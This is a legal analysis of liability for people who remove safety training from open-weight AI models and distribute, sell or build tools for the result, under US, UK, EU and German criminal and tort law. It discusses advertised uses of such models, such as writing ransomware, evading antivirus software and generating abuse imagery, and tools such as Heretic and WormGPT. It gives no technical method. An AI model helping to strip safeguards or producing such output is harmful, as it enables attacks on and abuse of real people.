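The United States has no general offence of supplying hacking tools. When it ratified the Budapest Convention in 2006, it reserved the right not to apply the tool provisions to programs for damaging data or disrupting systems. The closest part of the CFAA covers trafficking in passwords. The Ninth Circuit's *15.30 Trafficking in Passwords*, a model jury instruction, requires proof that the defendant knowingly dealt in passwords or "similar information" for entering a computer without authorisation, and intended to defraud. The offence would cover Storm-2139's keys if Microsoft's allegations are right, but not model weights, because they don't give access to anyone's account.

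Section 2512 of the federal criminal code bans selling devices that the seller knows, or has reason to know, are primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications. It also bans advertisements that promote any other device for that use. Congress has passed no similar law for software that writes malware.

American prosecutors therefore usually charge a tool's supplier with conspiracy or with aiding someone else's intrusion. Neither charge can rest only on the supplier's knowledge of the crime. In Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (2025), Mexico argued that American gun makers had aided illegal sales because they knew that some dealers supplied traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously threw the case out. It held that a supplier aids a crime only by taking part in it and wanting it to succeed, and that being indifferent to what some customers do is not enough.

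### Two distributors

Two people might post the same model with its safety training removed. One describes it as uncensored and suitable for research and fiction, while the other advertises it as a model that writes ransomware and gets past antivirus software.

Anna is probably safe in the United States, where a prosecutor would have to show that she wanted her users to commit crimes. She is probably also safe under the EU rules, because it is hard to call a model without safety training a program adapted primarily for breaking into computers. Refusals cover many subjects unrelated to hacking, and they also obstruct lawful security work. A prosecutor might still argue that removing the safety training adds only the ability to answer forbidden questions, and so adapts the model for crime.

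Anna faces more legal risk in Britain. If thousands of people download her model, she may well believe that one of them will use it in an attack. Section 3A doesn't specify whether the likely offender can be anybody or must be a particular person. If it can be anybody, the distributor of any popular security tool would be at risk, which is a reason to expect courts and prosecutors to resist that reading. Anna's position would be much worse if a user told her that the model had helped him break into a company and she then sent him an improved version.

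Ben faces much greater legal risk in Britain, where offering an article with the necessary intent is an offence even if nobody accepts the offer. American prosecutors would normally have to prove either that he helped a customer commit an intrusion that took place, or that he agreed with someone to commit one.

Oddly, under the German and EU rules, Ben's liability could depend on whether he stripped the model himself, even though his file is identical to Anna's. If he did, his advertisement is evidence of why, and a court could conclude that he adapted the model for crime. If he only copied Anna's upload, the advertisement shows his own intention but not why she made the file. His lawyer could argue that a general model doesn't become a hacking program because a reseller describes it as one.

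Toolmakers are even further removed from any intrusion. Heretic is not designed to commit a hacking offence, because altering files on the user's own computer is not one. A prosecutor would have to argue that Heretic assists an attack by helping to make a model that then helps an attacker.

### Advertising as evidence of intent

Prosecutors can rarely prove directly what a supplier intended, so they often rely on how the supplier found customers. In Direct Sales v. United States (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a drug wholesaler's conspiracy conviction for selling huge quantities of morphine, which was lawful for medical use, to a country doctor. The Court treated the quantities and the wholesaler's efforts to increase them, including bulk discounts and aggressive mail-order promotion, as evidence that the wholesaler had joined the doctor's illegal trade.

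Software cases are similar. Taylor Huddleston wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely, which both company technicians and spies can use. He sold it on a forum popular with hackers, pleaded guilty in 2017 to aiding computer intrusions, and was sentenced to 33 months in prison. Colton Grubbs called his similar program, LuminosityLink, a tool for system administrators, but advertised that it could install itself without the victim noticing and avoid antivirus software. He admitted knowing that some customers were using it on computers without permission, and was sentenced to 30 months in 2018. Because both men pleaded guilty, neither case tested whether a jury would convict on advertising alone. But Grubbs's case suggests that calling a program an administrator's tool offers little protection when its advertised features are useful mainly against unwilling victims.

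Advertising that appeals to lawful customers is much weaker evidence. Mexico complained that the gun makers promoted military-style weapons and gave some guns Spanish-language names, and the Supreme Court replied that these products were legal and popular with ordinary buyers. The uploader who advertised a GLM-5.3 derivative for offensive cybersecurity could similarly argue that the model is legal and appeals to authorised testers. A prosecutor would want to know where the advertisement appeared, whether the seller checked that customers had permission to attack their targets, and what the seller told customers who asked for help. Promotion to professional red teams, as on Abliteration's sales page, favours the seller unless private messages contradict it. US free-speech law also limits punishment for publishing a model or praising its capabilities.

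A prosecutor would have had a stronger case against the seller of WormGPT than against Anna. The seller offered it on a hacking forum in 2023 as an alternative to ChatGPT for illegal work. It was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open-weight model, and trained further on material about malware. That extra training would help to show that the seller had adapted the model for crime, which Anna's general removal of safety training would not. The seller later softened the description, banned some criminal uses and closed the service within months. No prosecution for selling WormGPT or its imitators appears to have been reported, so nobody knows how a court would treat such a case.

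Prosecutors have had more success against end users. In October 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a man of creating malware with the help of generative AI and gave him a suspended prison sentence. He had used ordinary public chatbots and concealed what the code was for. The charge concerned the malware, so prosecutors didn't need to show that anyone had removed a model's safety training.

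## Offences tied to a particular harm

The Japanese man who made malware with public chatbots would have committed the same crime with a model stripped of its safety training. Many other offences also depend on what someone built a model for or did with it, regardless of who owns it. Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach, arguing that statutes, not private licence terms, should define and restrict bad uses of AI. Legislators have gone furthest with sexual imagery, where the United Kingdom has passed a law against the mere possession of certain models. Weapons and terrorism laws mostly concern instructions and assistance, so a supplier's liability usually depends on what the supplier knew or intended. In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits all of these offences.

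### Abuse-image generators in British law

British law already made it a crime to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but it did not cover the models that produce them. According to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders further train ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) discovered an anonymous web page that linked to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It also found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

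Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for use in creating abuse images or facilitating their creation. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the term covers model weights and small add-on files that change what another model can generate. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone used it to produce an image. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

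The section doesn't specify what a maker must have known or intended. The words "for use" suggest that producing abuse images must be a purpose of the work, not just a capability of the finished model. People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they prove that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. The maker has no such defence, presumably because someone who builds a generator for that purpose knows what it is.

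Other defences protect people who receive a generator without asking for it and don't keep it unreasonably long, people preventing or investigating crime, the intelligence agencies, and the communications regulator Ofcom. Independent researchers get no general exemption, but according to the factsheet, ministers can permit chosen organisations to possess generators for purposes such as testing. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, says organisations will also be able to check models' protections against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

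A hosting site commits no offence by storing a generator that a user uploaded, provided it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. The offence also applies to British nationals and companies acting abroad, and to managers who consent to a company's offence or knowingly ignore it. It doesn't cover a foreigner who modifies a model abroad, but anyone in Britain who downloads the model possesses it. None of this was in force on 25 August, when the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still showed section 72 as awaiting commencement.

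The offence would rarely cover the stripped models that Heretic produces, because Heretic works on language models, which write text. A person who disables an image model's general nudity filter is a harder case, because the change makes it easier to produce abuse images but also lawful nudes and medical illustrations. In its factsheet, the government says it is targeting people who optimise models specifically for abuse imagery and that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A court would apply the Act and not the factsheet, but the Act's phrase "adapt a thing for use" supports the same reading. The person would be in a far worse legal position if they had trained the model on abuse images or offered it on a forum where offenders trade such images.

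### Nudification tools in British law

A nudification tool turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. In England and Wales, it has been an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create it, since the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* took effect on 6 February. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the image must appear to be a photograph or film of the person, to be of an adult, and to show them in an intimate state.

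Since 29 June, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has also made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as" a generator of such images. The offence carries a maximum sentence of three years and, unlike the one for child abuse imagery, doesn't cover possession.

Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier had made or offered the thing for that use. They don't have to prove what the supplier intended. The supplier has a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to stop people using it without the consent of the person pictured.

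This defence is hard for a modifier to use, because they may have removed exactly the steps that the original developer took. It is also hard for anyone who distributes weights, since they have far less control over users than a company that sells access to a model. The defence matters only if the reasonable-person test is met. Someone who posts a general image model without its filters and describes it as a tool for artists can fairly argue that the test isn't met, but sample pictures of undressed celebrities on the download page would undermine that argument. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) has given police guidance on the offence since 15 October.

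Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a further offence of developing or making available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. The law firm may mean the two image-generator offences, which also apply to services. A separate chatbot offence would matter more to people who sell access to language models whose safety training has been removed.

### American law on images and services

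American law mostly targets intimate deepfakes and the businesses that offer to make them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent, including a realistic AI-generated fake. If a fake shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove, among other things, that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Platforms that carry users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

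The Act covers images of people, not model weights, so it doesn't stop anyone from posting a model stripped of its safety training or require a site to take one down. It also doesn't cover a person who makes a fake image and keeps it private.

Some states have begun to regulate the tools. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* reports that Texas and California have passed laws targeting operators of nudification services, and that Minnesota was the first state to prohibit online services from offering the tools at all. Minnesota's law took effect on 1 August 2026 and carries civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. People whose pictures have been altered can also seek damages, according to MPR News' *Despite lawsuit, Minnesota's nudification law is in effect* (2026).

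The Minnesota law may apply to some people who distribute weights. CBS News' *Minnesota Gov. Walz signs first-of-its-kind law* reports that it prohibits "the access, download, or use" of nudification technology, subject to an exception. The law would obviously target a downloadable image model that someone has tuned to undress people, but it is less certain to cover a general image model without its filters, for much the same reasons as in Britain.

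Elon Musk's xAI has sued to block the law, arguing that it violates the company's and its users' free-speech rights. Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) objects that the ban could also cover satire and pictures people make of themselves. A federal judge declined to suspend the law in early September, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). He found that the balance of equities, which compares the harm to each side, "weighs heavily in favor of the state", as quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The ruling applies only while the case continues, and the constitutional question remains open.

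Federal law has no offence of possessing an abuse-image generator, but a prosecutor might try to treat the model as an image. The federal definition of a "visual depiction" includes stored data that is "capable of conversion into a visual image". If a model had memorised particular abuse photographs and could reproduce them, its weights would arguably fit that definition. The argument resembles the one that songwriters used successfully in Munich and has the same limit, since the prosecutor would have to prove that the model can reproduce specific pictures. Whether anyone had removed the model's safeguards would not matter.

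### United States v. Anderegg

In the leading American case on AI-generated abuse images, the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), the government alleges that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, installed the open model Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitalia, and produced hundreds of realistic sexual images of children. He allegedly sent some to a minor on Instagram. Meta reported the message, and police traced the account to him.

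Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending them to a child under sixteen. They did not charge him over the altered software. Once section 72 of the British Act is in force, the added components alone might support a charge under it if prosecutors could show that he had added them to make such images.

The appeal concerned only the possession charge. Anderegg relied on Stanley v. Georgia (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that people may possess obscene material in their homes. The government can still punish home possession of sexual images of real children under Osborne v. Ohio (1990), because making those images involves abusing a child. But in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002) the Court refused to extend that reasoning to images made without any real child, and the government conceded that none of the charged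 images showed a real child. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. It expressed "some concerns" about the distinctions in the older cases but held that only the Supreme Court could change them.

The judges were uncomfortable with the result. The judge who wrote the opinion also wrote a concurrence, joined by one colleague, asking the Supreme Court for new guidance, as the advocacy group PACT explains in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*. Calvert (2026) also calls on the Court to clarify the law in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*. Prosecutors could argue that training data connects even a "virtual" picture to a real child, since researchers have found abuse images in datasets used to train image models. The government did not develop this argument fully enough for the court to resolve it,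 according to The Daily Wire's *You Can't Be Charged for Possessing AI Child Porn, Court Rules*.

The ruling leaves the production, distribution and transfer charges in place, so a person who makes such images on a private computer can still face prosecution in the Seventh Circuit for making them, even if the government can't punish that person for keeping them. The ruling also does not protect someone whose images show a real child.

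### Instructions for making weapons

Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code is the American offence that best fits a model that explains how to build a bomb. It forbids teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so. The maximum sentence is 20 years. But prosecutors must prove either that the defendant intended someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence, or that the defendant gave it to a particular person knowing that this person intended such a crime.

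Both versions have produced convictions. Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website that hosted explosives instructions written by someone else, pleaded guilty and received a year in prison in 2003. Jarrett Smith, an American soldier, pleaded guilty in 2020 to sharing bomb-making information online, including with an undercover agent, and received 30 months. Austin's case shows that a distributor need not have written the material, but he admitted the intent by pleading guilty, so the case doesn't show that hosting alone is enough.

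Anna, the distributor who posts a stripped model for research and fiction, has neither state of mind. She may suspect that one of her thousands of downloaders is planning an attack, but she doesn't know of a particular person who is. If a man tells her that he wants to blow up a building and she then sends him the model, she clearly has that knowledge. Her lawyer could still argue that she distributed software, not information about explosives, since the model produces no such information until the man prompts it. That argument would be weaker if she ran the model herself and sent him its answers.

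The biological-weapons statute, section 175, is further from what a model supplier does. It punishes anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, with sentences of up to life, and model weights are none of these things. The section also covers anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation obtain such a weapon, which could include a supplier who tuned a model for a group that was trying to culture a pathogen. A person who merely posts a general model does not have the required knowledge of any such project.

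### Terrorism offences

American law punishes material support for terrorism under two main provisions. Section 2339A covers support for listed violent crimes, whoever commits them, and section 2339B covers support for foreign organisations that the government has designated as terrorist. "Material support" includes any property, tangible or intangible, and any service, so supplying weights or access to a model could qualify. Section 2339B doesn't require the supplier to share the organisation's aims. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court upheld it even as applied to people who wanted to teach such groups to resolve disputes peacefully.

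The Court distinguished support given to a group, or in coordination with it, from independent activity that may happen to help the group. A public upload looks much more like independent activity, but selling an account to a customer who says he works for Islamic State looks like support. The seller could be guilty even if the customer wanted only translations.

British terrorism law depends less on the supplier's intent, as the table shows.

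| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | General-purpose stripped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Teaching weapon-making or distributing information about it | Intent that someone use it for a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans one | Only with evidence of such intent or of a particular recipient's plan |
| 18 U.S.C. 175 | Developing or holding a biological weapon, or assisting a state or organisation to do so | Knowledge | Very unlikely |
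| 18 U.S.C. 2339A | Providing support for listed violent crimes | Knowledge or intent that the support is for such a crime | Only with knowledge of a planned crime |
| 18 U.S.C. 2339B | Providing support to a designated foreign group | Knowledge that the group is designated or engages in terrorism | Possible for direct supply, unlikely for a public upload |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 54 | Providing instruction in weapons, including to the public at large | None beyond the act itself, but a wholly non-terrorist purpose is a defence | Arguable, with a good defence for most suppliers |
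| Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Recording or possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist | Knowledge of the kind of information it is | Doubtful for the weights; much clearer for saved answers |
| Terrorism Act 2006, section 2 | Distributing a terrorist publication | Intent or recklessness about encouraging or assisting terrorism | Unlikely |

Section 54 is the British provision that could be extended furthest. It covers explosives, firearms, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it treats instruction as provided when someone makes it generally available. A prosecutor could argue that posting a model that will readily explain bomb-making counts as providing instruction. Anna would have to offer some evidence that her purpose had nothing to do with terrorism, and her description of the model and her correspondence would probably be enough. The prosecution would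 then have to disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt. The same argument could also apply to the developers of many unaltered models, which answer some of these questions too, though few people would say that those developers are giving weapons training.

The House of Lords held in R v G (2009) that section 58 does not require prosecutors to prove a terrorist purpose, only that the accused had the material and knew what kind of information it contained. If a model has memorised a bomb-making manual, its weights might count as an electronic record of that information. But removing safety training adds no information to the model and only makes it more likely to output what it has memorised, so this reading would also criminalise people who hold the unmodified original. A user who asks for instructions and saves the answer is at much greater legal risk, unless they have a reasonable excuse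 such as journalism or academic research.

Section 2 of the 2006 Act is unlikely to apply because of its definition of a terrorist publication. If prosecutors rely on a publication's usefulness to terrorists, they must show that some readers would understand it to be available wholly or mainly to help terrorists. A general model does not meet this test unless its distributor presents it as being for that purpose, for instance by posting it in an extremist chat room with suggested targets.

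### Aiding and abetting

When an offence doesn't cover suppliers directly, prosecutors can try to show that the supplier aided the person who committed it. American federal law punishes someone who aids a crime as if they had committed it. In Rosemond v. United States (2014), the Supreme Court held that aiding requires an act that furthers the crime and an intent to help bring it about, which normally means knowing about the crime in advance.

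The gun makers' case, Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos, shows that merely knowing some customers will commit crimes is not enough to establish aiding. Mexico lost partly because it had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with. It had also complained that the makers failed to impose stricter controls on dealers, and the Court replied that failures to act rarely amount to aiding.

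The Court had reasoned similarly in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), where the family of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies for aiding Islamic State. The companies knew that the group used their platforms and could have done more to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else and had no meaningful connection to the attack.

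A prosecutor could try to distinguish both cases. The gun makers and social media companies had, at most, failed to add a precaution, whereas a modifier commits an affirmative act by removing an existing one, which makes misuse easier. This difference would help rebut an argument that the modifier did nothing. It wouldn't establish intent, because the modifier offers the same file to novelists, security testers and criminals, and may not know that a given criminal exists. On present law, publishing a general-purpose stripped model is therefore very unlikely to amount to aiding a crime in the United States, though answering a customer's questions about how to get a better ransomware program out of it could amount to aiding one.

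British prosecutors can also use sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, which criminalise acts capable of encouraging or assisting an offence, even if nobody goes on to commit it. Section 44 requires intent, while sections 45 and 46 require only that the accused believes an offence will take place and that the act will help. Section 46 applies even when the accused doesn't know which of several offences will be committed.

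A distributor who reads a forum full of fraudsters praising her model, and then posts an update for them, could hold that belief, but someone who thinks only that misuse is possible does not. The Act also has a defence for people who acted reasonably in the circumstances, which a court could use to protect a publisher of security research. These sections probably expose distributors in Britain to more risk than the terrorism offences do, because they can apply to almost any crime, including fraud.

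### Whether code is speech

An American defendant could also argue that the First Amendment protects publishing a model. Courts first considered this idea in disputes over encryption. The government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code is expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in the meantime, so the decision is not binding.

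In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The case involved a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Neither Junger nor Bernstein said that the government can't regulate code. The Sixth Circuit expected judges to weigh the government's interests against the restriction, and the Bernstein panel left open whether its reasoning applied to object code, which people don't normally read.

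In Universal v. Corley, the DVD-decryption case, the Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny because the ban was aimed at what the program did. Under that test, a restriction is valid if it serves a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. A law that targets speech because of its content faces strict scrutiny, which few such laws survive.

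### Incitement and instruction manuals

Speech can lose First Amendment protection when it leads to crime, but only under strict conditions. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of "revengeance" at a rally. It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Posting a model stripped of its safety training doesn't urge anyone to do anything, and any crime may be months away, so distributors would be safe if Brandenburg were the only test.

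Imminence may not be the right test for instructions. Rice v. Paladin (1997) concerned *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. A buyer followed many of its suggestions when he murdered three people in Maryland, and the victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin. To get a ruling on free speech before trial, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book and that the book had assisted this killer. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment doesn't protect someone who deliberately gives a murderer detailed help, whether or not the crime is imminent. The parties settled before trial.

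Prosecutors might cite *Hit Man* against the seller of a model for ransomware, but the ruling relied heavily on Paladin's concession, which few distributors would repeat. The court suggested that the First Amendment may bar liability when a publisher merely knows or could foresee that someone might misuse information, since otherwise the publisher of a chemistry textbook could be liable. The Justice Department had reached a similar view earlier that year in a report to Congress on bomb-making information. In 1999 Congress passed section 842(p), which is probably constitutional because it requires intent or knowledge. If Congress removed that requirement so that the offence covered Anna, she could challenge the law and might well win.

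### Keeping a model at home

Anderegg also bears on whether the United States could copy Britain and ban possession of an abuse-image generator. A defendant would argue that if Stanley protects the pictures, it must protect the means of making them in private. The government's best answer is that Stanley rested on the right to read and watch what one likes at home, and that the Supreme Court said in that decision that governments could still ban home possession of things such as drugs, guns and stolen goods. Stanley would therefore not protect the owner of a model if the model is more like a gun than a book.

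A ban only on models trained on real abuse photographs would have a further justification, because the model's existence would exploit the children in those photographs again. That justification would not extend to a ban on every image model without a filter, which would also cover a great deal of lawful art.

### Whether publishing weights is speech or supplying a tool

Much therefore depends on whether courts classify weights as speech, which they have not yet settled. The first argument that weights are speech is that a language model produces text. A law against models that answer questions about explosives would single out a subject because of what people might learn about it, which looks like a rule about content. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech, even when the information is a commercial database of doctors' prescriptions.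 Researchers also publish weights so that others can check and build on their findings, much as Junger's programmers shared code. Weidmann could add that releasing a stripped model expresses his objection to what he calls censorship.

One argument against treating weights as speech is that people don't read them to learn the publisher's opinion. The protection in Junger rested on people communicating through source code, and weights are closer to object code, which Bernstein did not cover. A model's answers are also not obviously anyone's speech, since neither the modifier nor the distributor has chosen or seen them. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a Florida judge said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

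*Corley* poses problems for both sides. It supports regulating what software does, but the program in that case unlocked DVDs, whereas a language model's function is to write. A rule aimed at that function is hard to separate from a rule aimed at the words. The government has an easier case with image generators, because a law can target output that the First Amendment doesn't protect, such as obscenity. It also has an easier case with malware, because the harm comes from running the code, not from reading it.

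Courts will most likely treat weights as partly expressive and examine each law closely. An offence that requires intent to help a bomber, or that covers a model built to make abuse images, has a good chance of being upheld. A general ban on publishing models that don't refuse would be much harder to defend, because it would also stop novelists, terrorism researchers and security testers from getting a model that answers lawful questions.

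British courts would approach the same ban differently. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression, but it allows restrictions that are necessary and proportionate for aims such as public safety and preventing crime. A British judge could therefore accept that publishing weights is expression and still uphold the ban. Even if the judge found that the ban breached the Convention, the court would usually have to apply it if it were set out in a clear Act of Parliament.

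## Negligence and product liability

Many of the criminal offences fail against suppliers of stripped models because prosecutors must prove what a supplier knew or intended. An injured person who sues for compensation often has less to prove, and doesn't need to own the model or have a contract with anyone. In the United States the two main claims are negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, and strict product liability, which applies when a commercial seller's product is defective, even if the seller was careful.

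Suppose a large developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 in the summer of 2026. A hobbyist removes its safety training with a free tool and posts the result online. In January 2027 an American firm starts selling access to the modified model under its own brand. A customer uses it to write ransomware that shuts down a clinic in Fresno, California, and Maria, a heart patient there, misses urgent treatment and suffers permanent injury. The attacker is plainly liable to her, but he may be abroad, unidentified or penniless, so her lawyer will also consider suing the firm, the hobbyist, the toolmaker and the developer. The Institute for Law & AI has told US senators that existing law will do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI. Maria's case shows some of the difficulties with relying on it.

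### Duty and carelessness

Maria must first show that the person she is suing owed her a duty of care. California law generally requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others. People usually have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's wrongdoing unless they created the danger. In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest had created the risk.

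Stripping a model and selling access to it are also positive acts, so the hobbyist and the firm would struggle to argue that they had merely failed to help. They would have a better chance in New York, whose highest court held in Hamilton v. Beretta (2001) that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because so many people stood between the makers and the criminals. The toolmaker and the developer are similarly remote from Maria's attacker, but the firm dealt with him directly.

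Maria must then prove that the defendant was careless. Judge Learned Hand expressed the usual test as a formula in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose that checking customers and monitoring their requests would cost the firm $200,000 a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $100 million attack by half a percentage point. The precautions would prevent an average of $500,000 in losses a year, so a careful firm would take them. However, nobody has reliable figures for P, and a jury would judge by impression. Ignored complaints, or a customer's message about locking a clinic's files, would probably influence the jury more than any calculation.

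The hobbyist can't monitor anyone who downloads the file, so the realistic precautions were to keep the model's refusals about malware or not to post it at all. Either would have deprived security testers of a useful tool. The toolmaker can make the same argument more strongly, because software that strips safety training has many lawful uses and the toolmaker didn't choose which model to strip or what to do with it.

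A developer can be careless too, for instance by releasing a highly capable model without testing how easily people can misuse it. A claimant would want evidence like Fasano and colleagues' finding that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards, though that finding comes from a competitor of Z.ai.

All four could also raise the First Amendment as a defence, since it limits civil judgments as well as prosecutions. This defence is strongest against negligence claims. The *Hit Man* ruling depended on the publisher's admitted intent, so it would not help Maria against someone who was merely careless. The defence would be harder for the firm to use than for the hobbyist if Maria sued over the firm's failure to vet customers rather than over what the model wrote.

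### Whether the attacker's crime ends the claim

Maria must also show that the carelessness caused her injury, which usually means showing that she would have escaped injury if the defendant had taken care. She might have been injured anyway, because the original model might have written the same ransomware, or the attacker could have switched to one of thousands of other stripped models. The firm's records could answer the first point if they showed the attacker complaining that the original had refused. The second point is harder to answer, especially in a claim against the hobbyist, whose model was one of many.

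Even if a defendant's conduct caused the harm, the connection may be too remote for liability. Defendants often argue that a deliberate crime is a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves them of responsibility. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, rejects this argument when the likelihood of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who gives a stranger the keys to someone's house can't use this defense if the stranger burgles it.

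Two California cases about stolen vehicles show how much liability depends on the particular danger. In Richards v. Stanley (1954), the state's supreme court held that a driver who left her key in the car was not liable when a thief injured someone with the car. A year later, in Richardson v. Ham, it upheld liability against owners who had left a bulldozer unlocked overnight. Some young men had started it and couldn't stop it. The court thought a bulldozer was likely to attract meddlers and could do enormous damage in their hands. Maria would compare a stripped model with strong hacking abilities to the bulldozer, and the defendants would compare it to the car. The cases support her only in part, because neither involved someone who set out to hurt people.

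Lawsuits against gun makers are a closer analogy to claims against people who release models without their safety training. In Ileto v. Glock (2003), the Ninth Circuit allowed negligence claims to proceed under California law against a manufacturer accused of knowingly supplying more guns than the lawful market could absorb. Congress then passed a statute protecting gun makers, and the claims against Glock failed under it in 2009. That statute doesn't protect people who publish software.

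Advertising can help a claimant, but she has to connect it to the attack. In Merrill v. Navegar (2001), victims of a shooting at a San Francisco office sued the maker of the gunman's pistols, which had advertised them as resistant to fingerprints. The victims lost mainly because of a California statute, since repealed, that protected gun makers, but there was also no evidence that the gunman had seen the advertisements. If the firm had promised "ransomware without refusals", Maria would want proof that this promise had attracted her attacker.

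If Maria wins her negligence claim, California law makes the firm responsible for all her financial losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only for its own share of her compensation for pain and suffering. A jury would probably assign most of the fault to the attacker. The clinic has a weaker claim for lost income. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), the state's supreme court refused to let businesses recover purely financial losses after a leak drove their customers from the neighbourhood. The clinic would therefore have to show that the ransomware damaged its property.

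### Whether a model is a product

Under strict product liability, a plaintiff would not have to prove carelessness, but the doctrine applies only if the model counts as a product. American courts developed these rules for physical goods. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had chosen using an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were ideas, not a product, although it suggested that software might be different.

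In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the Florida case that left open whether a chatbot's output is speech, Megan Garcia sued over a chatbot app after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 the judge held that the app could be a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that she relied on the claims being about defects in the app's design, not what it expressed. She also let a claim continue against Google, which had allegedly supplied a component and helped to integrate it. That reasoning is harder to apply to a developer that only publishes weights and has no part in what others build. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

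Judges in California have disagreed about similar claims. In October 2023 a state judge in Los Angeles refused to treat social media platforms as products but let negligence claims against them proceed. A month later a federal judge in Oakland examined the platforms feature by feature and allowed some product claims. Maria would use the federal judge's method and argue that refusals are a design feature that the modifier removed. The firm would reply that its model hurt her only through the text it wrote, as the mushroom book did. She could reasonably answer that nobody needed to read or believe the ransomware for it to work.

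Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the activities that fall outside the natural scope of product liability, and criticises product liability law for focusing on consumers. The Vermont Legislature's *H.792* (2026) would settle part of the argument by making generative AI systems products, except when people use them strictly for peer-reviewed research.

### Sellers, hobbyists and free models

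Strict liability applies to people in the business of selling or distributing products, not to someone who sells a used lawnmower to a neighbour. A hobbyist who posts a model without its safety training for free, or a toolmaker who publishes free software as a private project, would probably escape it. Either would lose some of that protection by charging for support or using the release to promote a business.

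Strict liability can apply to products that are given away. American courts have applied it to companies that hand out free samples, because they do so to win customers. A developer that publishes free weights to attract business to its paid cloud service is arguably doing the same, unlike a university that releases weights so that others can check its research.

The firm is clearly in business, but it may say that it sells a service. American law generally applies negligence to services, so a patient can't sue a surgeon under strict product liability for a bad operation. But the firm's service is almost entirely automated software, and the app in Garcia also ran online. The service argument will probably matter less than the dispute over whether software is a product.

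### When the missing safeguard is the selling point

A design defect normally means that a product is more dangerous than it should be. The firm's customers got the model they wanted, which never refuses. Under California's two tests, from Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits.

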